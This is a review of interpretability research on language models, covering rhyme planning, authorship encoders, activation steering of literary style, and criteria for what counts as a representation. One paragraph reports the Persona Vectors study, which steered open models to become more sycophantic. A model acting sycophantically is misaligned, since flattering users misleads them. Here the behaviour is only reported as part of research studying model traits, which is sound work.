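Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a similar result by steering 23 open models. They subtracted the average activation for lines with one rhyme from the average for lines with another, and added the difference at a single token. Adding it at the last word worked in every model, but adding it at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Size alone can't explain this, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed no such effect under patching.

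*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports the least favourable result, from tests on four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a feature for a rhyme word at the newline made that word the *first* word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme unchanged. Replacing the newline's whole residual stream in every layer changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin regards this as a limit on how far the Claude finding generalises, not a refutation of it. That seems fair, because *Where's the Plan?* also found almost no effect at the newline in models this small.

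Lindsey and colleagues tried their intervention on Claude at each token of the prompt and found that it worked only at the newline. When Jacopin did this with prompts that stopped just before the rhyme word, the intervention worked almost only at the final token, but random features also had their largest effects there. An intervention may therefore work at only one position because any intervention has the most influence there. This explanation is less likely for Claude, where the newline comes several words before the rhyme, but the test should include random features as a control.

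### Do models write towards the rhyme?

A model can store a rhyme early without using it to choose the words in between. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore call something a plan only if it causes the later word and shapes the earlier words so that the later one fits. They tested Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using graphs like those used for Claude.

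In the larger models, the first line activated features for its rhyme sound, such as "-ayed". Most of the second line then seemed to involve little planning. Near the end of that line, features that marked the approaching line break made the models attend back to the first line and retrieve the sound.

Hanna and Ameisen then weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger models produced the new rhyme in up to about 40% of couplets. To test whether the earlier words in the line helped set up the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from lines written with and without this intervention, then steered the model towards the new rhyme as it completed them. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the altered wording hadn't made it easier to produce.

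Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a different test. They removed the first line and the last word, then asked the model to finish what was left. "Soaring above bathed in a golden", for example, suggests "light" even without a rhyme to match. All 23 models supplied a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance would predict, which they take as evidence of planning even in models with one billion parameters.

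This test is probably more sensitive, because only the line's wording can supply the rhyme. But a line's subject can supply the rhyming word without any planning, as when a couplet about stars ends in "night". Steering the same first line towards a new rhyme partly answers this objection, and the steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original. However, the steering vectors came from averages over 85 lines per rhyme, and lines that end in "night" or "light" may also share a subject.

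The two studies could both be right if small models plan only the last few words. Hanna and Ameisen found some evidence of this in a minority of couplets, where features for a particular word such as "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". Maar and colleagues found something similar in Gemma 2 9B, where steering at the newline made the model more likely to write "sun and rain" than "every trick" near the end of a line. Two attention heads accounted for 59–93% of such effects in four couplets. The evidence for planning a whole line from the newline still comes mainly from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

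### Recognising authors with the same encoder

An experimenter can't test for authorship by checking a single word. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues, 2026) instead studied models that search a collection for passages by the same team of academic authors. All the models started from ModernBERT, an encoder, which turns each token of a passage into a vector but doesn't write text. They were trained on the same data with the same loss function, which was lower when a model rated two passages by one team as more similar than passages by different teams. The models differed only in how they compared two passages.

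One model averages the vectors in each passage and takes the cosine between the two averages. Another uses late interaction, which compares individual tokens. For each token vector a(i) in passage A, it finds the most similar vector b(j) in passage B, then adds up these best matches:

score(A, B) = Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(a(i), b(j)).

Suppose texts A and B both contain the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), while C contains (0.71, 0.71) twice. All three averages point in the same direction, so B and C are equally similar to A when we compare averages. Token-level comparison gives B a score of 1 + 1 = 2 and C only 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.42. Kulumba and colleagues also credit token-level comparison with preserving word order, but neither score changes if we reorder the vectors. Word order affects the scores only through its effect on the vectors the encoder produces.

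Recall@20, the share of correct passages found among the first 20 results, was 0.121 with averaging and 0.485 with token-level comparison. Averaging scored lower than E5 (0.167), an ordinary search encoder not trained on authorship.

Probes should have detected a clearer representation of style if the better model had learned one. Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer to predict nine kinds of stylistic measurement, including word length, punctuation and function-word frequency. For four of the easiest properties to predict, the table shows the largest share of variance that the probes explained at any layer.

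| Property | Averaging | Token-level comparison | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average word length | 0.575 | 0.580 | 0.576 |
| Frequency of "we" | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.493 |
| Frequency of "the" | 0.496 | 0.496 | 0.496 |
| Frequency of full stops | 0.493 | 0.468 | 0.479 |

The probe scores for these traits are nearly identical across the models, so they can't show which model is better at finding authors or explain why one does it four times as well as another.

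However, Kulumba and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the gap doesn't come from what the encoders learned. Their probes tested for simple surface traits using the average of each passage's vectors, so they would miss anything an encoder represents only in individual tokens. Token-level comparison is designed to use that information. The researchers themselves caution that the encoders' full representations may differ.

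It is also uncertain how much of the authorship signal is style. The wrong passages came from the same academic field as the query, but a team may have its own speciality within that field. A small test of 48 queries therefore took the correct passage from a different field and the wrong one from the query's own field. Token-level comparison chose correctly 46 times and averaging 42 times, so something about a team's writing seems to persist when the subject changes.

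### An unclear patching result

Kulumba and colleagues also used patching to find the layer where each encoder gathers information about authorship. They ran the encoder on a passage by the wrong team, replaced its activations at one layer with those from a passage by the right team, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They report that the correct ranking returned at about layer 10 with averaging, but only at layers 15 to 16 when the model compared single tokens or pairs of tokens.

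The procedure they describe should not produce this pattern. Replacing all of a passage's activations at any one layer guarantees full recovery with token-level comparison, yet they report results below chance in many of the earlier layers. The passages differ in length by up to five tokens, but this seems too small to have such a large effect.

The averaging model makes the problem worse. The patched version combines the outputs of several layers before averaging, so any layers before the patch would still contribute information from the wrong passage. Patching should then work best in the earliest layers and less well in later ones, which is the opposite of the reported result.

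They may have replaced the activations at only some tokens, but they don't report this. Their ranking measure also needs a patched score for both passages, but they define only one patched run. Without knowing what they replaced, we can't conclude anything about where the encoders gather authorship information. The probe comparison doesn't depend on this experiment.

Kulumba and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect different layers. With averaging, each of a passage's *m* tokens gets 1/*m* of the training signal, which they argue pushes the encoder to combine information early. They say that token-level comparison sends a signal only to the best-matching tokens, so the encoder can combine information later. By their formula, though, every token in passage A has a best match and therefore gets a signal, so only tokens in passage B can be left out. The prediction could still be correct,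 but it needs a clear measurement to support it.

*Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tested Melville's style by switching off GPT-2 neurons that distinguished his prose from imitations. But the paper gives the largest effect size as 1.4 in one place and 3.12 in another, so its results can't be used as evidence.

### Why rhyme is easier to test

A researcher can change a couplet's rhyme by replacing one word, but can't turn Austen's prose into Woolf's that way, because the evidence for either author is spread over the whole passage. Their passages also differ in subject, not just style.

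The two sets of experiments also test different abilities. The rhyme studies change what a model writes, while Kulumba and colleagues study encoders, which only compare passages for similarity. Even a valid patching result for those encoders would only show how a model recognises a team of authors. A model that writes in an author's style might use a different mechanism.

Rhyme is also hard to test in some respects. Researchers largely agree on how to score the last word of a line, and their results for it are fairly consistent. They disagree about whether the rest of the line prepares for that word, which can't be checked in a dictionary.

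An authorship experiment could have some of the advantages of rhyme if it tested one habit at a known place, such as Hamilton's use of "upon". A researcher could give a model a page by Hamilton or Madison, then a new sentence that stops where either "on" or "upon" would fit. Patching an attention head's output from a Hamilton page into a Madison page could show whether that head makes "upon" more likely. The pages should come from little-known letters and not contain "upon", so that the model can't recall the text or repeat the word. A positive result would help explain how the model uses this one habit of Hamilton's, but each of his other habits would need a separate test.

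## Steering: producing a style by changing activations

Unlike patching, steering doesn't need two texts with matching tokens, so it suits open-ended prose. A researcher can derive a direction from a collection of Shakespeare's writing and add it to the model's activations while the model answers a question about happiness. If the answer becomes Shakespearean, the direction can be used to control the style.

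### Making a steering direction

The usual recipe needs one collection of texts in the target style and another in a contrasting style.

1. Run the model on both collections and save the activations at one layer.
2. Average the activations within each collection.
3. Subtract one average from the other: v = mean(styled) − mean(contrasting).
4. While the model writes, replace each activation *h* at that layer with h + αv.

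The number α sets the strength of the steering. Suppose the average activation is (3, 1) for Shakespeare's lines and (1, 2) for modern paraphrases. Then *v* is (2, −1), and with α = 0.5 the activation (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5). A negative α pushes the output towards modern prose.

The direction *v* includes every average difference between the collections, so if the Shakespearean texts mention kings more often, *v* will partly represent royalty. Pairing each line with a paraphrase removes most differences in subject, but not the content that comes with a style, such as Owen's father in the clock scene.

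### Why strong steering breaks the text

At a single layer, α = 1 moves the average contrasting activation to the average styled one. Larger values push activations beyond where they usually are when the model reads real text in that style. The effects of steering at several layers add up, because each layer passes on the residual stream it receives. If *v* is similar at three neighbouring layers, using α = 1 at all three moves the activation by about three times the difference between the two averages.

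A large push also drowns out other information. Each part of a transformer rescales its input to a standard size before using it, so a component's influence depends on its share of the whole activation. Take an activation of length 10 at right angles to a *v* of length 5:

| α | Original activation's share of the squared length |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 8 | 6% |

At α = 8, the next layer receives almost the same vector for every token, so the vector carries little information about the subject or the sentence so far. The model then tends to repeat the words *v* promotes, and each repetition makes the next more likely.

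### Emotions and a Shakespearean answer

In *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA. They computed directions from restaurant reviews, Reddit comments labelled by emotion, and 18,395 Shakespearean sentences paired with modern versions. They added the directions at layers 18 to 20, where probes had also worked best.

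Steering changed the tone of answers to subjective prompts, such as a request to describe a piece of artwork, but had almost no effect on factual questions. Steering too strongly made the text incoherent. One answer steered towards sadness described a woman with "a sadly sadly sadly sadly" and continued in the same way.

The directions also encoded subject matter. When steered with the direction for positive reviews, the model answered a question about family life in 1980 by describing breakfast, lunch and dinner. The positive and negative reviews were all of restaurants, so food in general should have cancelled out. Perhaps satisfied customers wrote more about their meals and dissatisfied ones more about the service.

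For Shakespeare, the study shows only one steered answer. Asked to define happiness, the model wrote of a soul "freed from the bondage of sorrow", used "wherein" three times and commended the soul to the Lord. The answer is antiquated, but it sounds more like a prayer book than a play. The direction may represent old-fashioned English in general, and it also made the answer religious. Steering was applied with α = 1.6 at three layers, which could add up to nearly five times the natural difference.

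Members of the same group later tested whether readers notice steering (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026, *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*). They had 190 native English speakers rate texts from a version of Llama 3 8B steered at every layer. The table shows how strongly the raters perceived each target emotion, on a scale from 0 to 7.

| Target emotion | No steering | α = 0.35 |
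|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Stronger steering made the texts harder to understand, and Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15. They left out strengths above 0.35 because the text often became incoherent. Joy had already peaked at 0.30.

These ratings are good evidence that people notice the change, except for surprise. But Diallo and colleagues count emotion as style, and an answer that expresses disgust usually differs in content from one that doesn't. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about controlling *how* a model writes.

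### Steering compared with prompting

A user can also get Shakespearean prose by asking for it in the prompt. *AxBench* (2025) compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning on a large set of concepts. A language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0, so an answer that only repeats the concept's name scores 0.

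In two Gemma 2 models, prompting scored 0.89 on average. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights, scored 0.62. The difference of means scored 0.24, and features from sparse autoencoders scored 0.17.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that this was unfair to sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled data to choose and name the features, steering came close to LoRA's score. This is a real improvement, but LoRA had scored well below prompting. Their method also needs labels, and finding concepts without labels was one of the main reasons for using dictionaries.

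It is unclear how well the benchmark's results apply to style. Its concepts come from the labels of dictionary features, which mostly describe topics. Its examples come from prompting a language model for a response that "incorporates elements related to" the concept. That instruction suits a topic such as casinos better than a habit such as delaying information, which isn't an element a writer can add to a story. In studies of style, the gap between steering and prompting is often smaller, as in the work on translation below.

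The same method works for character traits. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues instructed open models to show a trait such as sycophancy and then to avoid it, and subtracted the average activations of the second set of answers from those of the first. Adding the resulting direction to the models' activations made the models more sycophantic. Such traits affect both what a model says and how it says it, so they are only partly comparable to literary style.

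### Scoring generated style

Researchers can't directly measure whether a paragraph sounds like a particular author, so they use indirect scores. A common one uses a style embedding model, which is trained to give texts by the same author similar vectors. The score is based on the cosine similarity between the vectors for the generated text and a sample of the author's writing.

A model can get a very high style score by copying the target author's writing. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (Tran, Bao and Carpuat, 2026) rewrote texts to match the styles of Reddit and Twitter users. Simply prompting a Llama model to imitate a Reddit user scored best on all three style embeddings, because the model copied the user's posts. Its output averaged 23 times the length of the text it was meant to rewrite.

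A classifier trained to recognise a style can fail in a different way, by giving high scores to nonsense. In *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish human from machine translations of novels. When they steered extremely hard towards human translation, the classifiers labelled the output human with nearly 100% confidence for some languages, although most of it was nonsense. A high style score therefore means little without a separate check on meaning and fluency.

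Another way to measure imitation is to count the words that a generated text shares with the author's own writing. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this to test how well a steered model imitates individual users. But the count rises when the model repeats a user's favourite subjects as well as their favourite phrases. The study also uses GPT-5 to judge the texts on five criteria, one of which is whether the content is personalised.

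Language models can judge whole passages cheaply, but their agreement with readers varies. Diallo and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.78 between model and human ratings of text quality, ranging from 0.16 to 0.99. Their emotion classifier also detected little of the increase in anger that readers noticed.

Readers can tell us whether a change is noticeable and whether the result is good. However, Diallo and colleagues recruited their readers online, as did Tran and colleagues. Such readers can judge whether a post sounds angry or resembles a Reddit user's other posts, but judging an imitation of Woolf's handling of perspective probably takes more familiarity with her novels.

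### Seven aspects of an author's style

Most steering methods use one direction for a whole style. Tran and colleagues suspected that this mixes habits with different directions, so they split style into seven aspects: tone, vocabulary, perspective, structure, figurative language, syntax and surface features such as capitalisation.

For each aspect, they had the model rewrite a sample of the target author's writing four times, asking it to keep the meaning but reverse that aspect, for example by making figurative language literal. They subtracted the average activation of the four rewrites from that of the original sample to get a direction for each aspect. They then added these directions to the model's activations while it rewrote someone else's text.

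The method depends on whether the model can change one aspect without changing the others. For each aspect, Tran and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate how much 200 rewrites had changed along six of the seven dimensions. The middle column below shows how often the intended aspect changed the most, and the last column shows the style score when they steered Llama 3.2 3B with that aspect alone.

| Aspect | Intended aspect changed most | Style score |
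|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.985 | 0.310 |
| Tone | 0.935 | 0.427 |
| Syntax | 0.870 | 0.333 |
| Perspective | 0.635 | 0.403 |
| Figurative language | 0.505 | 0.463 |
| Structure | 0.255 | 0.399 |

The rewrites for structure scored only slightly above 0.167, the score expected from picking an aspect at random. It is hard to reorganise a text without changing its syntax and wording, while swapping a few words leaves most of the text intact.

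The vocabulary direction was the cleanest of the six but produced the lowest style score. The highest score came from the figurative language direction, which was one of the least clean. This may be because a rewrite that changes many things at once yields a direction that contains more of the author's habits. The high score is therefore weak evidence that the model has a separate representation of figurative language.

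Combining the directions for figurative language, tone, perspective and structure raised the score to 0.485. The merging method weights each coordinate by its relative size in each direction and by how well that direction agrees with the others. A plain average scored 0.442, less than figurative language alone. A single direction made by contrasting the author's style with neutral text scored 0.055. Any one of the six aspects in the table therefore gave most of the improvement, perhaps because these directions contrast the author with an opposite style instead of a neutral one. But the seventh aspect, surface features, scored only 0.103, so the choice of contrast can't be the whole explanation.

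### The shared direction and its residuals

Tran and colleagues found that the aspect directions all pointed broadly the same way. After they removed the main shared component, 60% of the pairs of residuals had negative cosines. They interpreted this as a shared "backbone" of authorship plus aspect-specific parts that conflict.

The negative cosines are partly a matter of arithmetic. If we remove the direction of the average from a set of vectors, the residuals sum to zero. Suppose that there are *n* residuals, all of length *L*, and that their average cosine is *c*. The squared length of their sum is then

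0 = nL² + n(n−1)L²c, so c = −1/(n−1).

For six aspects, the average cosine must be −0.2, even if the aspects have nothing to do with style. Tran and colleagues removed the first principal component instead of the average, and their residuals differ in length, so −0.2 is only a rough guide. But when all the vectors point in roughly the same direction, the two procedures give similar results, so we should expect mostly negative cosines.

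Part of the shared component also comes from how the directions are computed. Each aspect direction is the same sample of the author's writing minus an average of four rewrites. Two directions would therefore have a cosine of about 0.8 even if the sample and the rewrites were unrelated random vectors of equal length.

The same model also wrote all the rewrites. If it always writes tidier sentences than the Reddit user, every direction includes that difference. Tran and colleagues accept that the shared component may partly reflect the model. If so, steering along it might move text away from the model's habits and towards those of almost any Reddit user. One could test this by steering with one user's shared component and scoring the result against other users.

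A different experiment gives better evidence about the residuals. Tran and colleagues steered with

v = u + βR,

where *u* is the shared direction and *R* combines the residuals. They changed β while keeping *u* fixed:

| β | Style score |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.153 |
| −0.5 | 0.192 |
| 0 | 0.267 |
| 0.5 | 0.310 |
| 1 | 0.339 |
| 1.5 | 0.359 |

Setting β to 1 or −1 adds the residuals at the same size but in opposite directions, so size can't explain why one score is more than twice the other. The direction shouldn't matter if the residuals were noise, so they seem to contain information about the target author. The experiment doesn't show that each residual represents its named aspect, though, because it reverses all of them at once. It also uses only one model and one style embedding.

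### Readers' preferences

Tran and colleagues also compared their method with TinyStyler, a model trained for this task partly on the same Reddit data. Readers saw a sample of a user's writing and two rewrites, and chose the rewrite that better matched the sample. They preferred the steered text in 114 of 210 judgments (54.3%) and TinyStyler's in 71, with 25 ties. Excluding ties, they preferred the steered text 61.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 53.3–69.7%).

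This is a respectable result for a method that needs no training on other authors, but the test used the 70 shortest examples, to save reading time, so it couldn't measure structure in longer pieces. TinyStyler's Reddit rewrites also averaged more than four times the length of the source texts, and readers may have disliked the extra material. GPT-4.1 chose the steered text more often than readers did, in 71.2% of non-tied judgments on the full Reddit set.

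The steered Qwen model scored higher than TinyStyler on one style embedding but lower on the other two. TinyStyler uses one of those two to guide its output, which may inflate its score there. On the simpler task of making sentences more or less formal, GPT-4.1 chose the two methods' outputs about equally often. Tran and colleagues expected this because using several aspects of style helps less when only one attribute changes.

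### One feature for "show, don't tell"

"Show, don't tell" is advice to convey emotion through actions and sensory details instead of naming it. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Presa and de Oliveira, 2026) claims that a single dictionary feature controls this technique in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

They had each model write 60 scenes under three conditions: freely, with an instruction to avoid clichés, and with an instruction to show and not tell. In each model, they picked the feature that increased most under the instruction to show and not tell but wasn't prominent under the instruction to avoid clichés. They then added that feature's direction to the model's activations while it described a couple breaking up over dinner.

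The Gemma sample is fairly convincing. It opens with the clink of silverware and the hiss of a steamer, and the man pushes his plate away untouched. But the unsteered version already has a woman stirring her pasta and a fork clattering on porcelain, so the steered version differs only in degree.

The Llama sample fits the claim less well. Presa and de Oliveira argue that steering replaced abstractions with sensory details, and the steered version does mention streetlamps and a corner table. But it also describes the evening "casting a melancholy veil over the soft glow within" and includes the phrase "the shadows of their hearts weighed heavy". This wording names the mood and then explains it with a metaphor. The passage is more lyrical than the unsteered one, but it doesn't clearly show more and tell less.

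In another part of the study, the researchers steered with the same Llama feature while asking the model about its inner experience, and the model wrote lines such as "my body is a story being read". A feature for lyrical language about bodies would explain both results. Such language would sometimes look like showing, because writers often show emotion through the body.

### Defamiliarisation and free indirect style

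Presa and de Oliveira also looked for free indirect style and defamiliarisation, Viktor Shklovsky's term for describing a familiar thing as if seeing it for the first time. For each technique, they wrote 12 pairs of passages in which both passages had the same content but only one used the technique. They avoided words for emotions in both versions so that they wouldn't mistake a feature that represents sadness for one that represents a technique.

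For defamiliarisation, one Llama feature passed their test in 7 of 10 cases. If each case was a choice between defamiliarisation and free indirect style, guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time. They report no such feature for Gemma. They found no clear feature for free indirect style in either model, and the candidate features tended to produce defamiliarisation instead.

They suggest that free indirect style is structural, since it depends on sentence fragments and the absence of phrases like "she thought". This is plausible, because a dictionary that codes one token at a time may easily miss whose thoughts a passage expresses. But the search used 12 pairs at one layer per model, so it could also have missed a feature that exists.

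Most of the study's causal tests use between two and seven random seeds per setting and a panel of five language models as judges. These judges can mistake incoherence for an effect of steering. When Presa and de Oliveira steered Llama with a randomly chosen feature as a control, the panel labelled the output "confusion" in six of seven runs because the text was incoherent. They now sensibly include two random features in each such test. Incoherence could still pass for defamiliarisation, because a garbled description of a familiar object, such as a teacup, also makes it seem strange.

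No human readers rated the texts, and the main evidence for "show, don't tell" consists of selected samples. The findings are interesting hypotheses about three features. A better test would mix steered, unsteered and randomly steered passages and ask readers who know the techniques to identify them.

### Imitating a literary translator

Two translations of one novel share their plot, characters and setting, so they are unusually useful for studying style. For example, one English translator of *Pinocchio* writes that the sea "plays funny tricks", and another writes that it "makes extraordinary changes".

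Scalena and colleagues used novels in seven languages, each with two English translations. Their classifiers distinguished the two human translations from each other and from a machine translation with 86% accuracy on average. They then tried to make three models translate in a chosen translator's style.

To steer the model, they compared dictionary features on 20 passages by the translator with those on machine translations of the same passages. They selected the 40 features that best distinguished the two sets and moved them towards the translator's typical values while the model translated. The table shows the average probability the classifier gave to the intended translator.

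| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 20 examples in the prompt | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Difference of means | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Dictionary features | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Dictionary steering did about as well as giving the model 20 examples, without reducing translation quality on a standard automatic measure. It was also faster, because the model didn't have to process the examples each time.

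The imitation is far from complete, however. For Llama, the classifier gave the two human translators a total probability of 0.59, of which little more than half (0.31) went to the right one. Steering therefore seems to have made the prose more like human translation in general without capturing much of the individual translator's style. Gemma 2 9B did better, with 0.33 out of 0.46. The features may capture the general difference more easily because they come from contrasts between human and machine translation. Contrasting the two translators directly would better isolate an individual's style.

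Chen and colleagues worked with texts that have no such parallel versions. They argue that ordinary activation differences mix users' styles with their usual topics, so they average dictionary features over everything a user has written and convert the result back into a direction. They report that changing the topics of the earlier texts hurt performance less with this method. But the average still includes features for topics, so if someone writes only about football, their "style" will include features for football.

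### Steering and the model's own mechanism

As with sentiment, being able to steer a style with a direction doesn't imply that the model normally uses that direction to produce the style. The direction may trigger a mechanism elsewhere in the network, just as a prompt such as "write like Shakespeare" can produce the style without explaining how the model does so.

Scalena and colleagues found that steering resembles prompting. They trained probes on prompted runs to predict whether a translation would look human or machine-made, then applied these probes to steered activations in the Gemma models. When steering had changed the classifier's label from machine to human, the probes assigned "human" an average probability of 0.93–0.94. When steering had not changed the label, the average was 0.07–0.12.

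The probes show that both methods leave similar information in the activations, and the researchers conclude that the methods probably work in similar ways. But different mechanisms can produce the same activations, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't study the mechanism inside the network.

Different directions can also produce similar results. In Tran and colleagues' experiments, the directions for tone, perspective and structure all produced style scores of about 0.4. In the translation study, a difference of means and a set of dictionary features both moved Llama's output towards the intended translator's style. At least some of these directions probably differ from the one the model uses without intervention, if it uses a single direction.

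The strength of the steering also matters. Researchers can measure the range of activations along *v* when the model reads real Shakespeare, and keep steered activations within it. If the style appears only far outside that range, as may be the case for the answer about happiness, the model is in a state that Shakespeare's text never produces.

Another test is to prompt the model to write in the style, then remove *v* from its activations. If the archaic words and inverted sentences remain, the model can evidently produce them without *v*. If they disappear while the text stays fluent and on topic, and removing random directions of the same size has no such effect, this is much better evidence that the model was using *v*.

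## What would count as understanding a representation

An ablation can show that a model uses a direction to write Shakespearean prose, but not whether the direction represents Shakespeare, old plays or archaic English in general, or how the model computes it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes hypothetical scientists who could record and change any activity in a brain. Many philosophers and psychologists have argued that this access alone would leave them far from explaining thought. Researchers already have almost that much access to neural networks, so they need a further standard for deciding when they understand a representation.

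### Information, use and error

In machine learning, people often call any activation a representation. Philosophers of cognitive science usually mean something more demanding, an internal state that stands for a property and helps explain what the system does. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns this stronger idea into tests for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

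- It carries information about the property.
- The system uses that information to perform a task.
- An activation can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding regards these as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition. Carrying information and being used correspond closely to what we called "readable" and "used", but the possibility of error is new.

The test for information is a probe that works on new inputs. If *Z* is the property and *h* the activation, the information that *h* carries about *Z* is

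I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is our uncertainty about the property before seeing the activation and H(Z | h) is what remains afterwards. Say that half the passages in a set are by Virginia Woolf and half by George Eliot, so that our uncertainty about the author starts at one bit. If a probe's average loss on new passages is 0.3 bits, the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about the author.

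Containing information about a property is far too weak a criterion by itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that a model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does, under the mild assumption that the sentence can be recovered from the activations. They can't contain more, because processing a sentence doesn't add information about it. By this criterion, a network carries information about every property of its input, including those that make no difference to its output.

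To test whether a model uses a property, Harding proposes an intervention that makes the property harder for every plausible probe to read, while leaving the answers of probes for other properties nearly unchanged. If the model uses the property, its output should then get worse in an expected way. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If the intervention has removed the information that the subject is singular, the two verbs should become about equally likely. If the model instead switched to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, the intervention would have changed the tense, which is no evidence that the model had been using the subject's number.

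Harding illustrates misrepresentation with an imagined case in which BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If BERT then becomes more likely to accept the sentence, the original activation misrepresented the word, and this error helps explain why BERT rejected it.

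Some notions of information rule out errors like this. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes, the philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. On that view, BERT's activation can't carry the information that "waltzes" is a verb, because it isn't one. Harding instead relies on a correlation over many inputs, which can hold even if a single input is an exception.

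*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation to a task. A direction might then represent irony when a model labels reviews but not when it writes a story, and a single representation could no longer explain the model's success at both. This objection seems reasonable, though a researcher could meet it by running the same tests on several tasks. The paper also argues that misrepresentation doesn't explain anything on its own, so the possibility of error need not be a criterion. That criterion is still worth keeping, because a researcher must decide exactly what an activation is supposed to represent before calling it wrong.

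The tests also can't be carried out in full, because nobody can train every plausible probe or hold every other property constant. Harding accepts that the evidence will always be a matter of degree. If two properties always occur together in the data, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

Some other philosophical accounts require a representation to share the structure of what it represents, as a map does. The ring that Engels and colleagues found for the days of the week would fit these accounts well, because consecutive days sit next to each other in activation space. A single direction that separates two authors would fit them poorly because it has so little structure.

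### Explanations in words

Harding starts with a named property and tests for it in the activations. Researchers who work with feature dictionaries usually start with a direction and then describe it in words. On this approach, we understand the direction if someone who has only the description can predict where it will be active in new text.

A language model usually makes these predictions. In simulation scoring, it reads the description and a new passage, then estimates the activation at every token. The score is the correlation between its estimates and the real activations. In detection scoring, it only decides whether the direction is active in each passage, and the score is the share of correct decisions. In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to explain the roughly 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL and scored the explanations by simulation. More than 1,000 neurons, a tiny fraction of the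 total, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. A correlation of 0.8 accounts for only 0.8² = 64% of the variation in a neuron's activity.

Detection scores depend heavily on the choice of passages. Suppose a feature is active in 50 of 100 test passages, and the description "ships at sea" leads to correct decisions about 45 of those and 48 of the rest, for a score of 93%. If the inactive passages come from random web pages, hardly any will involve the sea, so "sailors" or "old adventure stories" might score almost as well. To tell these descriptions apart, the test would need adventure stories set on land and modern news reports about shipping.

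A description can also score well without telling us anything about what the network has learned, as Heap and colleagues found with random networks. Knowing when a neuron is active is different from knowing what it does. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online debate among researchers held when GPT-4 was the leading model, one participant suspects that a neuron that responds to French text may do something nobody can explain, but only when the text is in French. A model can have several of these neurons, and they are unlikely to all do the same job. The label "French" would then correctly describe when each neuron is active without explaining much about what it does.

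### Swapping the variables of an algorithm

Causal abstraction requires an account of the computation as well as the representation. A researcher writes a simple algorithm and matches each of its variables to a part of the network. Changing that part must then affect the network's output in the same way that changing the variable affects the algorithm's output.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit that has four inputs, each 0 or 1. One variable, B₁, is 1 if the first two inputs match and 0 if they don't. Another, B₂, does the same for the last two inputs. The output is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. They also describe a small neural network that performs this task. Its first hidden layer has four neurons, which compute

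max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄) and max(0, x₄ − x₃).

The first two neurons are both zero exactly when x₁ and x₂ match, so together they can play the part of B₁. The other two can play the part of B₂. An interchange intervention tests this match:

1. Choose a base input, such as (0, 0, 1, 0). Here B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, so the output is 0.
2. Choose a source input, such as (1, 0, 1, 1). Here B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 1, so the output is again 0.
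3. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give B₁ its value from the source input. Both variables are now 0, so the algorithm's output is 1.
4. Run the network on the base input, but replace the activations of the first two neurons, (0, 0), with their values from the source input, (1, 0). Let the later layers run as usual.
5. Check whether the network's output is also 1.

Neither input produces a 1 without the swap, so the network can't pass by copying the answer from one of them. The swap is ordinary activation patching, but causal abstraction also uses the algorithm to predict what every swap should do. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches this prediction.

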